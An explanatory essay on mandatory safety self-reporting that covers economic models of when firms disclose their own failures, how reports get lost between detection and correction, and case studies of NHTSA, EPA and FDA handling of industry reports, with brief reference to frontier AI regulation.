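# Enforcing mandatory safety self-reports, and the role of weaknesses disclosed only internally

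## What is mandatory safety self-reporting, and where can it fail?

Mandatory safety self-reporting is a legal duty on an organisation to tell an outside body about its own failures and hazards. Hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have worked under such duties for decades. Newer laws, including California's SB 53, extend them to the companies that build the most capable AI models. The record in older industries is mixed. Organisations often fail to make reports that the law requires, and the reports they do make may go unread or lead to no action.

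A *self-report* is an organisation's report to an overseer about its own failures, hazards or safety findings. The *overseer* is the body that receives self-reports and can act on them, usually a regulator or inspectorate, or a higher command in the armed forces. The *reporting trigger* is the event or finding that makes a report compulsory. For example, when a US company releases a hazardous substance, the release is the trigger. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) notes that failure to report such a release can bring fines or prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself. The paper considers reports of harm already done. Some safety laws also require organisations to report hazards that have not yet hurt anyone and the results of their own tests.

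The definition of a reportable event determines what an overseer can expect to learn. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which mostly means harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as two days for the infrastructure case, ten for a death, and fifteen otherwise. A *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, does not trigger a deadline.

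Reports also differ in what prompts them. An *event report* follows a particular occurrence, usually against a deadline. A *periodic report* is due on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. American hospitals make both, according to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a memorandum from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia had mandatory systems for reporting specific harm events, mostly the most serious ones. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, separately required routine infection figures, and hospitals that did not send them faced a 1 percent cut in payments. A *report of findings* passes on what an organisation has learned from its own tests or reviews, possibly before anyone is harmed.

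The difference between periodic and event reports matters most when a report is missing, because an overseer will notice a missed due date but can't tell a missing event report from a month with nothing to report. An overseer who never heard that a test took place has no reason to ask for its results.

Safety reporting can be mandatory or voluntary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries and found that mandates generally cover severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. That leaves a lot of evidence to voluntary reporting. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. Voluntary reporting can also miss many events. HHS OIG found that hospitals reported only seven of 79 harm events that they had recorded but had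 no duty to report.

### Who learns of a weakness

An organisation can keep knowledge of a weakness internal, or disclose it to the overseer in confidence, to the parties it affects, or to the general public. European data protection law uses all four audiences, depending mainly on the risk. The regulation's *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* requires a company to document every personal data breach internally, including its effects and the remedy. If the breach poses a risk to people, the company must notify the supervisory authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide, *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, the company must make a public communication instead, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

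An *internally disclosed weakness* is one that someone has recorded or reported inside the organisation but nobody has passed to the overseer. The term covers anything from a line in an engineer's log to a memo that the whole board has read. The data protection rule limits how private such a record can be, because the authority must be able to use the internal file to check whether the company notified it when it should have.

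Publishing details of a security flaw can help attackers before anyone has fixed it, which is one argument for telling the overseer in confidence. For AI, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that companies share details of how they train their models with government alone, but share information about risks, harms and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for public disclosure in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, especially where governments have few resources to look.

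### Why overseers rely on self-reports

The organisation holds the safety evidence because its staff run the plant or train the model and know which test results looked odd. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a study of US environmental enforcement, Pfaff and Sanchirico observed that firms can also audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than a regulator can.

Every inspection costs money, and most may find nothing. Kaplow and Shavell model how self-reporting reduces this cost. Without self-reporting, an authority examines each person with probability *p*, at a cost *c* per examination, so it spends *pc* per person. With self-reporting, people who have caused harm report it and pay a set penalty, and the authority examines only the rest.

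Suppose there are 1,000 firms, 200 of which have caused a harmful spill, and the authority inspects one firm in ten at $10,000 a visit. Without self-reports it spends $1 million. If all 200 come forward, it draws its one-in-ten sample from the other 800 and spends $800,000, and in the model the deterrent is just as strong. But firms come forward only if silence would cost them at least as much, which depends on the penalties and on the chance of an inspection. The authority can therefore never stop inspecting altogether. (Examinations in the model always uncover the truth, which is generous to real inspectors.)

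*Audits as Signals*, by Zeckhauser and his co-authors, describes it as common practice for agencies to require reports, audit a fraction of them and punish any underreporting they find. But auditing the reports cannot supply knowledge the organisation never had. Bommasani and colleagues consider this a serious limit in AI and want outside evaluators to fill the gap, because developers on their own do not fully understand the risks of what they build.

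A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the term differently, often by the amount of computation used in training. Kolt and colleagues list several kinds of safety findings that these companies produce. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, assist with a biological weapon or deceive people. Risk assessments use those tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, to judge how much danger a model poses with its safeguards in place. Incident records describe what went wrong, the causes and the response, and ideally include near misses. Testing before release cannot replace these records, because many risks become apparent only once people are using a model, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues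 argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. At first, only the company has much of this information.

### Six steps from weakness to correction

Before a self-report makes anyone safer, a weakness has to pass through six steps:

1. Someone detects it.
2. Someone recognises it as reportable.
3. The organisation reports it.
4. The overseer reads the report.
5. The overseer acts on it.
6. The organisation corrects the weakness, under threat of a sanction if it does not.

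The chemical industry has a precedent for this view of the problem. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) used more than 100 interviews at 20 facilities to develop a seven-stage framework that a site could use to find the weak points in its own near-miss programme.

Self-reporting can fail early, when an organization's own systems miss an incident. HHS OIG reviewed the medical records of 770 Medicare patients, found 299 harm events, and asked the hospitals what they had done about each. Hospitals answered for 266 events, of which their own incident reporting and surveillance systems had captured 94, or about 35%. Detection in AI also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

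According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm and explained them as known complications or side effects. Another 16% fell outside the hospital's own criteria. Such failures of recognition can be innocent. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

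Reporting rules can also give companies a convenient reason not to report. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Other rules leave the judgement to the reporting organisation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the provider itself assesses whether a near miss is material (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

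Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, 15 met the legal criteria for an external report, and hospitals reported five of those. Fifteen is a small number to generalise from, but two of the ten unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. In one of those cases, the patient had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not say whether anyone had reported it.

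The overseer must also read the reports and act on them, which is harder for outsiders to see. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses national arrangements for AI, treats the existence of a reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and published records of how officials handled specific incidents as separate criteria. That seems right, because a country can have a channel and a legal duty but no published record of what officials did. Reading reports is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years.

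Knowing about a problem also does not correct it. The hospital study gives a rough idea of how often organisations act on what they know. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and OR Manager (2025) reports that 11 led to safety improvements. The hospitals conducted these reviews themselves, with no overseer pressing them. The inspector general made four recommendations to federal agencies in a companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Its tracker lists all four as unimplemented, including one that was closed in November 2025.

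Losses at each step multiply. Suppose every step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then 80% of weaknesses get through detection, 64% through recognition, 51% through reporting, 41% through reading and 33% through action. At the end the organisation has corrected about 26% of them:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The 80% is an invented figure and the 26% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how little it helps to fix a single step. If reporting were perfect and the other five steps stayed at 80%, the share of weaknesses corrected would rise from 26% to 33%. To correct 80% of weaknesses, every step would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

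Real rates can be much lower than 80%. In an earlier HHS OIG hospital study, published in 2012, state rules required reports on 35 of 293 harm events, and hospitals reported three events in all. Even if all three were among the 35, fewer than one in ten made it through the first three steps, compared with about half under the 80% assumption.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Decades ago, the political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky made a similar argument when they multiplied the probabilities of the approvals a US federal programme needs and concluded that any success was a paradox. Alexander (1989, *Improbable Implementation*) objected that the result depended on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case. The same objections apply to the calculation above.

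Steps can fail together. Suppose that in half of all industries, firms are diligent and the overseer is well staffed, so every step succeeds, while in the other half each step succeeds 60% of the time. The average per step is still 80%, but the overall rate of correction doubles to 52%. The second half corrects only about 5% of its weaknesses, so it has nearly all the uncorrected ones. Retries can also raise the overall rate. If each step succeeded 80% of the time in every industry and every failed step got one more independent try, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the overall rate would be 78%.

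Improving one step can also make another fail. A broad trigger helps staff recognise more weaknesses as reportable, but it also sends the overseer more reports. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can flood a reporting system with reports of doubtful use, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of harms for much the same reason. An overseer that widens the trigger without hiring more people to read the reports may correct fewer weaknesses than before.

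## When does a company gain by reporting a weakness it has found?

A company gains by reporting a weakness if it can expect to lose less by reporting than by keeping quiet. Economists have modeled this comparison since the early 1990s, mostly for polluters. Their models explain why a reporting duty can work with few inspections, and why a company might ignore the duty or prefer not to find out what is wrong.

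### The basic comparison

Take a company that has caused some harm and knows it. If it reports, it pays a penalty *S*. If it stays silent, the overseer finds out with probability *p*, and the company then pays a larger penalty *F*. Silence costs it *pF* on average, so it reports if

*S* ≤ *pF*

This condition drives the savings on inspections in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If *F* is $1 million and *p* is 0.2, silence costs $200,000 on average. The overseer can therefore ask reporters for $200,000 and expect them to come forward. (At exactly $200,000 the company is indifferent, and the model assumes that it then tells the truth.)

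In the model, an 80% discount for reporting doesn't change companies' behaviour. Suppose a company could save money by skipping maintenance, and that a spill would follow. Without the discount, its expected loss from the spill is $200,000, so it would skip the maintenance only if that saved more than $200,000. With the discount, it reports the spill and pays $200,000 for certain, so the threshold is the same. A deeper discount would change behaviour. If companies that reported paid only $50,000, every company that could save between $50,000 and $200,000 would skip the maintenance and report the spill.

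Kaplow and Shavell also work out which companies the overseer should inspect. When harms differ in size, a company might confess to a small one to hide a large one. Under the best plan in their model, the overseer therefore most often inspects companies that report nothing, less often inspects those that report minor harms, and never inspects those that report the worst harm, because they have nothing left to hide. With a maximum penalty of $1 million and a $200,000 charge for reporting the worst harm, the overseer would inspect 20% of the companies that report nothing and about 11% of those that report a harm carrying a $100,000 charge.

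Reports also cost something to handle. Each company that comes forward saves the overseer *pc*, the expected cost of inspecting it, but adds (1 − *p*)*d*, where *d* is the cost of processing a case, because the overseer now handles cases that it would otherwise have missed. With *p* at 0.2 and inspections at $10,000, self-reporting saves money only if *d* is below $2,500. A standard form and a fine might meet that test, but a report that engineers have to study for a week would not. (The sum leaves out the benefit of hearing about a spill early enough to contain it.)

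Arun Malik's 1993 model also assumes that inspections can be wrong and that punishment is costly. According to Heyes's *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), Malik found that an overseer who requires self-reports audits companies less often but punishes them more often. Whether society gains then depends on the relative costs of audits and sanctions, the accuracy of monitoring, and how much pollution the overseer wants to prevent. The case for self-reporting is therefore less general than Kaplow and Shavell's simplest version suggests.

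### What disclosure costs the company

The penalty may be a small part of what a company fears. A report can delay a product, start lawsuits or lose the trust of customers. Call these costs *D*. Concealment has an extra cost of its own if it comes out, because courts and customers may treat a cover-up more harshly than the original weakness. Call that loss *H*. The company now reports if

*S* + *D* ≤ *p*(*F* + *H*)

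If the overseer completely forgives companies that report, *S* is zero, and if concealment brings no extra loss, *H* is zero too. With *F* still at $1 million, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, and *p* still at 0.2, the company reports only if *D* is at most $200,000, which is very little for a company with a product launch at stake.

If *D* is $10 million, *F* + *H* must reach $50 million. Better inspection alone cannot close a gap that large. Even if the overseer were certain to find out, a company facing a $1 million penalty would save $9 million by staying silent. More generous credit can't close the gap either, because *S* is already zero and the overseer would have to pay companies for their reports. Kaplow and Shavell observe that rewards for telling the truth would improve results in their model but are not allowed in practice.

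The overseer may not have to impose the full $50 million. If a concealed weakness is discovered, the company will probably face the lawsuits and delays it had hoped to avoid, so their $10 million cost counts toward *H* as well as *D*. Penalties and the damage from being caught hiding something must make up the remaining $40 million. The overseer can also reduce *D*, for example by keeping reports confidential. At *p* = 0.2, each $1 million reduction in *D* lowers the required *F* + *H* by $5 million.

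Competition also affects whether a company gains by reporting, because a company loses more from a delay when a rival is ready to take its customers. Rablen and Samuel find in *Self-reporting and Market Structure* that in a market with few sellers, self-reporting can raise or lower compliance, depending on how strong the competition is.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

Companies often don't know whether they have broken the law, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Occidental Petroleum, for example, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four Texas facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, cite this figure and examine what happens when a company has to investigate to find out whether it is breaking the law.

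The Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, which found that beer spilled during production was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the finding, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered by itself. The case gave other companies a reason not to report violations they found themselves.

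The incentive is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a plant has a leak that will do $1 million of harm and would cost $700,000 to fix. The overseer has a 30% chance of discovering the leak if the company has investigated, because an investigation leaves documents behind and employees who may talk. If the company has not investigated, the chance is 15%. (Pfaff and Sanchirico use these two percentages in an example of their own; the dollar figures are for illustration.)

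The overseer wants any company that knows about a leak to fix it whenever the repair costs less than the harm. It therefore sets the fine at $3.33 million, so that a 30% chance of being fined has an expected cost of $1 million. But a company that never looks for leaks faces only a 15% chance of the same fine, an expected cost of $500,000, while looking and then fixing would cost $700,000. So it doesn't look, even if the investigation is free.

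Other leaks cost more to fix than the harm they cause. A company gains nothing by finding one of these, and its expected fine doubles from $500,000 to $1 million. A company does not know in advance which kind of leak it has, but both possibilities discourage it from looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that public debate had focused on the extra exposure to fines and not on the other half of the problem, which was that the expected fine for companies that didn't look was too low.

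*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyses a similar problem with crimes by employees. When a company is liable for what its staff do, monitoring them may prevent some offences, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. Suppose monitoring cuts offences from ten a year to eight and raises the chance of detecting each one from 10% to 30%. With a fine of $1 million per offence, the company's expected fines rise from $1 million to $2.4 million. Doubling the fine gives the company even less reason to monitor, because monitoring then adds $2.8 million to expected fines instead of $1.4 million. Arlen's solution was to make the fine depend on how much effort the company put into monitoring.

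### Three remedies and the objections to them

The usual remedies are reporting credit, a duty to test, and legal protection for audit findings. Reporting credit reduces or waives the penalty for an organisation that promptly reports its own failure. The table shows what the company can expect to pay under each remedy for the leak that does $1 million of harm and costs $700,000 to fix, excluding the cost of the investigation and any cost of disclosure.

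| Rule | Never look | Look and fix | Look and leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $3.33 million | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | $1 million |
| Reporting credit: $1 million if the company discloses, $6.67 million if the overseer finds out | $1 million | $0.7 million | $1 million |
| Duty to test: $3.33 million, doubled if the company did not look | $1 million | $0.7 million | $1 million |
| Protected audit records, fine still $3.33 million | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |

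**Reporting credit.** In the second row, a company that investigated and kept quiet would face a 30% chance of the $6.67 million fine, or $2 million on average, so it prefers to disclose and pay $1 million, which still covers the whole harm. Not investigating would now also cost $1 million, so the company investigates and fixes the leak. The credit works here because the penalty for concealment rose.

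Under its 1995 audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waived the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if a company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. A company that met the other conditions but had no systematic programme got 75% off that part. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused, or might cause, serious harm. These exclusions protect deterrence, but they also mean that companies get no reduction for reporting the violations an overseer most needs to hear about.

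One objection is that companies will choose what to disclose, and may report minor violations in the hope that the overseer will leave the serious ones alone. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed for EPA credit were typically minor.

The other objection is that a discount lowers the cost of causing harm. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model a company for which misconduct pays even after fines. In one example, the company adopts a compliance programme that raises the chance of detection in each period from 40% to 60%, in return for a 40% discount on its fine. The misconduct lasts a third less time, but the company nearly triples its scale, and total expected harm rises by about a fifth. If the law had required the same programme without a discount, expected harm would have fallen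 by more than a quarter. If the base fine is halved, however, the discount reduces harm, so the example does not establish a general rule. Admati and her colleagues also conclude that discounts for self-reporting can increase harm.

American prosecutors have become more lenient toward companies that report their own misconduct. In May 2025 the head of the Justice Department's criminal division announced that companies would not be charged if they self-reported, cooperated fully and put things right. According to Admati and colleagues, federal prosecutors in Manhattan have since offered similar terms for fraud, even when senior leaders took part.

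The risk of full forgiveness depends on *D*, which a company still pays when it reports and is fully forgiven. If *D* is $10 million, causing the harm remains expensive, but if *D* is close to zero, a company that plans to report can do harm almost for free. Full forgiveness is therefore safest where disclosure is already costly, which is also where companies most need encouragement to report. Full forgiveness also depends on a real threat of punishment for companies that stay silent. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2021), in *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement*, conclude that leniency for self-reporters complements other enforcement and cannot replace it.

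**A duty to test** (the third row) punishes a company for not looking for weaknesses, whatever it later discloses or repairs. But an overseer can rarely see how hard a company looked. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability with rules that reward companies for compliance programmes and reporting. Pfaff and Sanchirico credit it with a list of the practical problems of tying fines directly to investigation.

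Pfaff and Sanchirico instead look for indirect signs of effort, such as how the overseer found the violation. A company that investigated is more likely to have left revealing documents, so the overseer could set a lower fine when such documents led it to the violation. In their example, 70% of the caught companies that investigated have left such documents, compared with 20% of those that did not. The incentives balance if the fine is four-thirds of the harm when documents turn up and eight times the harm when they do not. (The article prints the first figure as one-third, but the sums work only with four-thirds.) A regulator would find it hard to justify in court why a company owed six times as much for having no incriminating files.

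The overseer could also add a fine for any problem that the company would have fixed if it had looked. This punishes ignorance directly, but the overseer has to know roughly what repairs cost.

A duty to test is easier to enforce when the overseer knows exactly what to measure. American power plants must report key pollutants every hour, and they face penalties if they have no working system to do it. When nobody yet knows what the hazard is, the law can require a company to run tests, but requiring the right ones is much harder.

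**Protection of audit findings.** By the late 1990s, 21 US states had passed some form of audit privilege, a rule that keeps a company's self-audit out of evidence. Some also gave immunity for violations that companies found and corrected. In the last row of the table, privilege works perfectly, so the company can investigate without raising the chance of detection. But it still won't fix the leak, because fixing it costs $700,000 and leaving it alone costs $500,000. The overseer would also have to double the fine to $6.67 million to make up for the evidence it has given up.

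Privilege can also deny evidence to people the company has harmed. Immunity weakens the company's reason to prevent violations in the first place. Guerrero and Innes found this pattern in state data from 1989 to 2003, where privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

### How a lower fine can raise compliance

Many companies obey pollution rules even though the expected penalties are tiny. Heyes describes a study that found Connecticut recorded 800 violations in an average year and penalised 21 of them, with an average fine of $221. Livernois and McKenna tried to explain this in *Truth or Consequences?*, a 1996 working paper published in a journal in 1999. They concluded that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for non-compliance increase compliance, and a fine of zero minimises the cost of enforcement.

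Heyes explains the mechanism with a machine that removes pollution but sometimes stops, by accident or because someone switched it off. A company that reports the stoppage has to pay to restart the machine. It can avoid that cost by hiding the stoppage and leaving the machine off. The stoppage and the failure to report it are separate offences, but the fine for the stoppage affects whether a company reports it.

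Suppose restarting the machine costs $50,000, hiding a stoppage carries a $1 million penalty, and the overseer discovers one hidden stoppage in five. If the fine for the stoppage itself is $100,000, reporting costs $150,000. Hiding it costs, on average, 20% of $1.1 million, or $220,000, so the company reports the stoppage and restarts the machine. If the fine rises to $300,000, reporting costs $350,000 and hiding costs 20% of $1.3 million, or $260,000, so the company hides the stoppage and leaves the machine off. The higher fine discourages reporting because a company that reports always pays it, whereas hiding the stoppage cuts the chance of paying to one in five.

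The result assumes that reports lead to repairs, so the overseer needs the power to order repairs and check them. It also assumes that the penalty for concealment stays high while the fine for the stoppage falls, and that this penalty has some limit, because otherwise the overseer could raise the penalty and the fine together. With a zero fine, a company also loses much of its reason to keep the machine from stopping. This matters little if a restart repairs the damage, but a great deal if the first stoppage kills someone, so the argument is strongest for frequent, reversible failures.

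### Where the comparison breaks down

The inequality treats a company as one decision-maker, but the people who know about a weakness have their own gains and losses. An engineer who reports it may lose a bonus or make an enemy of her manager, while any saving on fines goes to the shareholders. A manager who expects to leave next year has little reason to worry about a penalty five years away. Penalties on individuals are one response, but Admati and colleagues show that a company that profits from misconduct can undo them by giving the manager a larger share of the profits or insuring her against the fine.

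People can also be more honest than the model assumes. *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment in which dishonesty was common, but participants reported more accidents when reporting was compulsory. Friesen and Gangadharan attribute this to a dislike of lying. Heyes notes that statistical estimates typically imply some honest reporting even without enforcement.

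Nobody knows *p* precisely. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever discovered. If the same were true of safety weaknesses, a company with a *D* of $10 million would report only if *F* + *H* reached $30 million. A worse problem is that *p* differs between companies. Suppose a company loses $1 million if it is caught hiding a weakness, and the overseer charges reporters $200,000 on the assumption that every company has a 20% chance of detection. A company that knows its own chance is 40% expects to lose $400,000 by staying silent, so it reports, while one that knows its chance is 5% expects to lose only $50,000 and does not. The reports would then come mainly from companies that the overseer was likely to catch anyway.

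Companies can also lower the chance of detection, *p*. Heyes describes plants with "sanitized areas", clean but useless sections that make an inspector less likely to find the violation. A firm could also buy the surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. Higher penalties and more frequent inspections make these investments more worthwhile. For this reason, his model supports fewer but more thorough inspections.

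Finally, the harm may exceed anything the company can pay. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible penalty, perhaps everything the offender owns, is at least as large as the harm, but this assumption fails for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a weakness with a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and reporting it would mean a delay costing $2 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the delay is worth it for society. But the company can lose only its $5 billion in a disaster, so its own expected loss is $250 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

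To make this company report, the overseer would need about a 37% chance of discovering the concealment before any disaster, and would then have to take everything the company owned. A large company can protect itself further by placing its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Heyes cites evidence of this practice in the United States.

The threat of prison can work when fines have reached their limit, and a company can't serve a manager's sentence. Kaplow and Shavell calculate that threatening to imprison people who conceal harm would reduce the number of inspections an overseer needs. In the basic model, nobody goes to prison because everyone who has done harm reports it. Once they allow for mistaken inspections, the overseer does punish some people for concealment, but all of them are innocent because the guilty have already reported themselves.

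## Why do regulators fail to read or act on the reports they receive?

A report has no effect until the overseer reads it and acts on it. Some weaknesses never reach the overseer. Boeing did not pass on everything its employees knew about the 737 MAX, and American military units have submitted false readiness reports. But regulators have also held good evidence of a hazard for years without acting. Their staff may analyse the reports badly, store them where few people can find them, or receive more than they can read. Sometimes nobody is responsible for responding.

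### Weak analysis: the General Motors ignition switch

A law passed in 2000 requires carmakers to send quarterly "early warning" data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They report the number of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, and submit every death or injury claim. They also submit many of their *field reports*, which describe a fault in a particular car.

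Between 2003 and 2013, General Motors (GM) sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on models that it later recalled for a faulty ignition switch, though those reports also covered other faults. If the driver's knee knocked the key ring, the switch could slip out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM did not notify NHTSA of a recall until February 2014. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

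*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that NHTSA had 13 people to screen all its incoming safety data. Four handled carmakers' reports, and nine handled voluntary complaints from drivers, which NHTSA relied on more. One man did the initial screening of about 330 complaints a day. He had other duties for half the day, so he could spend less than a minute on each complaint, and he set aside about 90% of them. Three of the people who screened air bag problems had no training in air bags.

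NHTSA's statistical work was also weak. To know whether 40 complaints about a car are a lot, an analyst needs to know how many a car without defects would attract. NHTSA often had no such baseline, so it could not separate a real trend from chance. Staff who interpreted the statistical tests told the auditors they had no background in statistics. One test gave different results on different runs, although its developer said identical data should always give the same result.

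Carmakers sorted their reports into 24 categories, though an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. When they asked which category to use, NHTSA's analysts left the choice to them. GM filed one report of a knee knocking the key under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about the same problem under "Steering", so a count by category would have shown three small problems rather than one. Some carmakers also wrote "strange odor" in their field reports to avoid the word "fire".

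The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that NHTSA did not check whether the data were complete. NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it. The head of its defects office said he relied on an "honor system". NHTSA's requests for the documents behind the numbers fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014, a drop that staff blamed on their workload.

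Even so, NHTSA received a clear and correct explanation of the problem. In February 2007 a Wisconsin state police report on a fatal crash in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt concluded that the key had probably slipped to "accessory", which stopped the air bags from opening. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off while the car was moving. GM passed the report to NHTSA that June, but coded the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, and neither noted the link between the key position and the air bags. NHTSA's crash investigators had suggested the same cause in April, in a report that the defects office did not review.

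That September a screener proposed an investigation into air bags in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had assumed the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and had noted that the cars had left the road. NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted to learn more quickly, so the screener monitored the problem. When he left in 2008, nobody took over the monitoring.

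In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents to NHTSA as .docx files, a format that was not on the agency's list of accepted formats and that its software could not read. Thirteen field reports from the next two years may have concerned the ignition switch, but NHTSA staff read only one of them before the recall. They noticed only afterwards that the software had skipped the others.

Some of this looks worse in hindsight. An air bag specialist told the 2007 panel that the two cars drew complaints at about the same rate as similar models, which was a fair argument against singling them out. Better statistics might not have changed that. NHTSA mainly needed someone who understood air bags to read the police report alongside the proposal.

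Managers also discouraged speculative proposals, and several screeners told the auditors that they held back ideas similar to ones already rejected. About 70% of the investigations that NHTSA opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, but an agency that mostly investigates cases likely to end in a recall will miss hazards whose cause is still unclear.

GM agreed in a May 2014 consent order to pay NHTSA $35 million, then the maximum penalty, for reporting the defect late. In September 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over concealing the defect. The audit did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, but it followed through poorly on earlier ones. DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan in response to a 2011 audit and still had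 not carried it out.

### Reports stored out of reach: chemicals and medical devices

American chemical companies must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they obtain information that a chemical poses a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. EPA expects these self-reports within 30 days. They range from short memos to full laboratory studies.

EPA used to post the reports in ChemView, a public database. It added 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. It then posted only one in nearly three years from January 2019, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). Two EPA scientists told the reporters that at least 1,240 had come in over that time. The official count was much higher. In November 2022, EPA (2022) announced that it had now published more than 3,300 reports dating from January 2019 to December 2021.

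Part of the cause was staffing. EPA (2022) explained in February 2022 that one employee had posted the reports by hand and had retired in December 2018. Colleagues who might have taken over were busy with other work on new chemicals, including an online tool that let companies follow their applications, which staff called the "pizza tracker". EPA told The Intercept that it had prioritized the tracker, but denied moving money to it specifically from the risk reports.

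The lapse in publication would matter less if EPA's own scientists were using the reports, but accounts conflict on whether they were. EPA says that staff with the right clearance could open electronic reports as soon as they arrived, and that assessors used them routinely. The two scientists said that the reports went into an internal system that was hard to search, and that nobody evaluated them. One called the system a "black hole". EPA rejected that description but conceded that parts of the system could be "cumbersome".

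The case of GenX, a chemical DuPont introduced to replace a toxic one, gives the scientists' account some support. DuPont sent EPA 16 substantial risk reports on GenX between 2006 and 2013, with laboratory evidence of cancer and reproductive harm. When The Intercept wrote about them in 2016, EPA had taken no action and seemed unaware of the studies. EPA published toxicity assessments in October 2021, based largely on what DuPont had sent years before. In the meantime, GenX had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

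EPA did not act on the GenX studies even though they were public in ChemView. Publication did let journalists find the studies and ask why EPA had done nothing. They could not have done this with the reports from 2019 onwards, because EPA had stopped posting them. EPA started posting again in January 2022, the same month that a group representing whistleblowers sued for the reports, as PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022) recounts. EPA now aims to post complete reports within a week.

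The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deliberately kept some reports separate from the rest. Makers of medical devices must report malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths that may involve their products, and FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. From 1997, it let some companies report well-known problems in periodic spreadsheets instead, which it did not publish. These were still mandatory self-reports, in a shorter form. FDA's *MDR Data Files* holds over six million records submitted this way, covering 1999 to April 2019, but the number of events is lower because some records are follow-ups to earlier ones.

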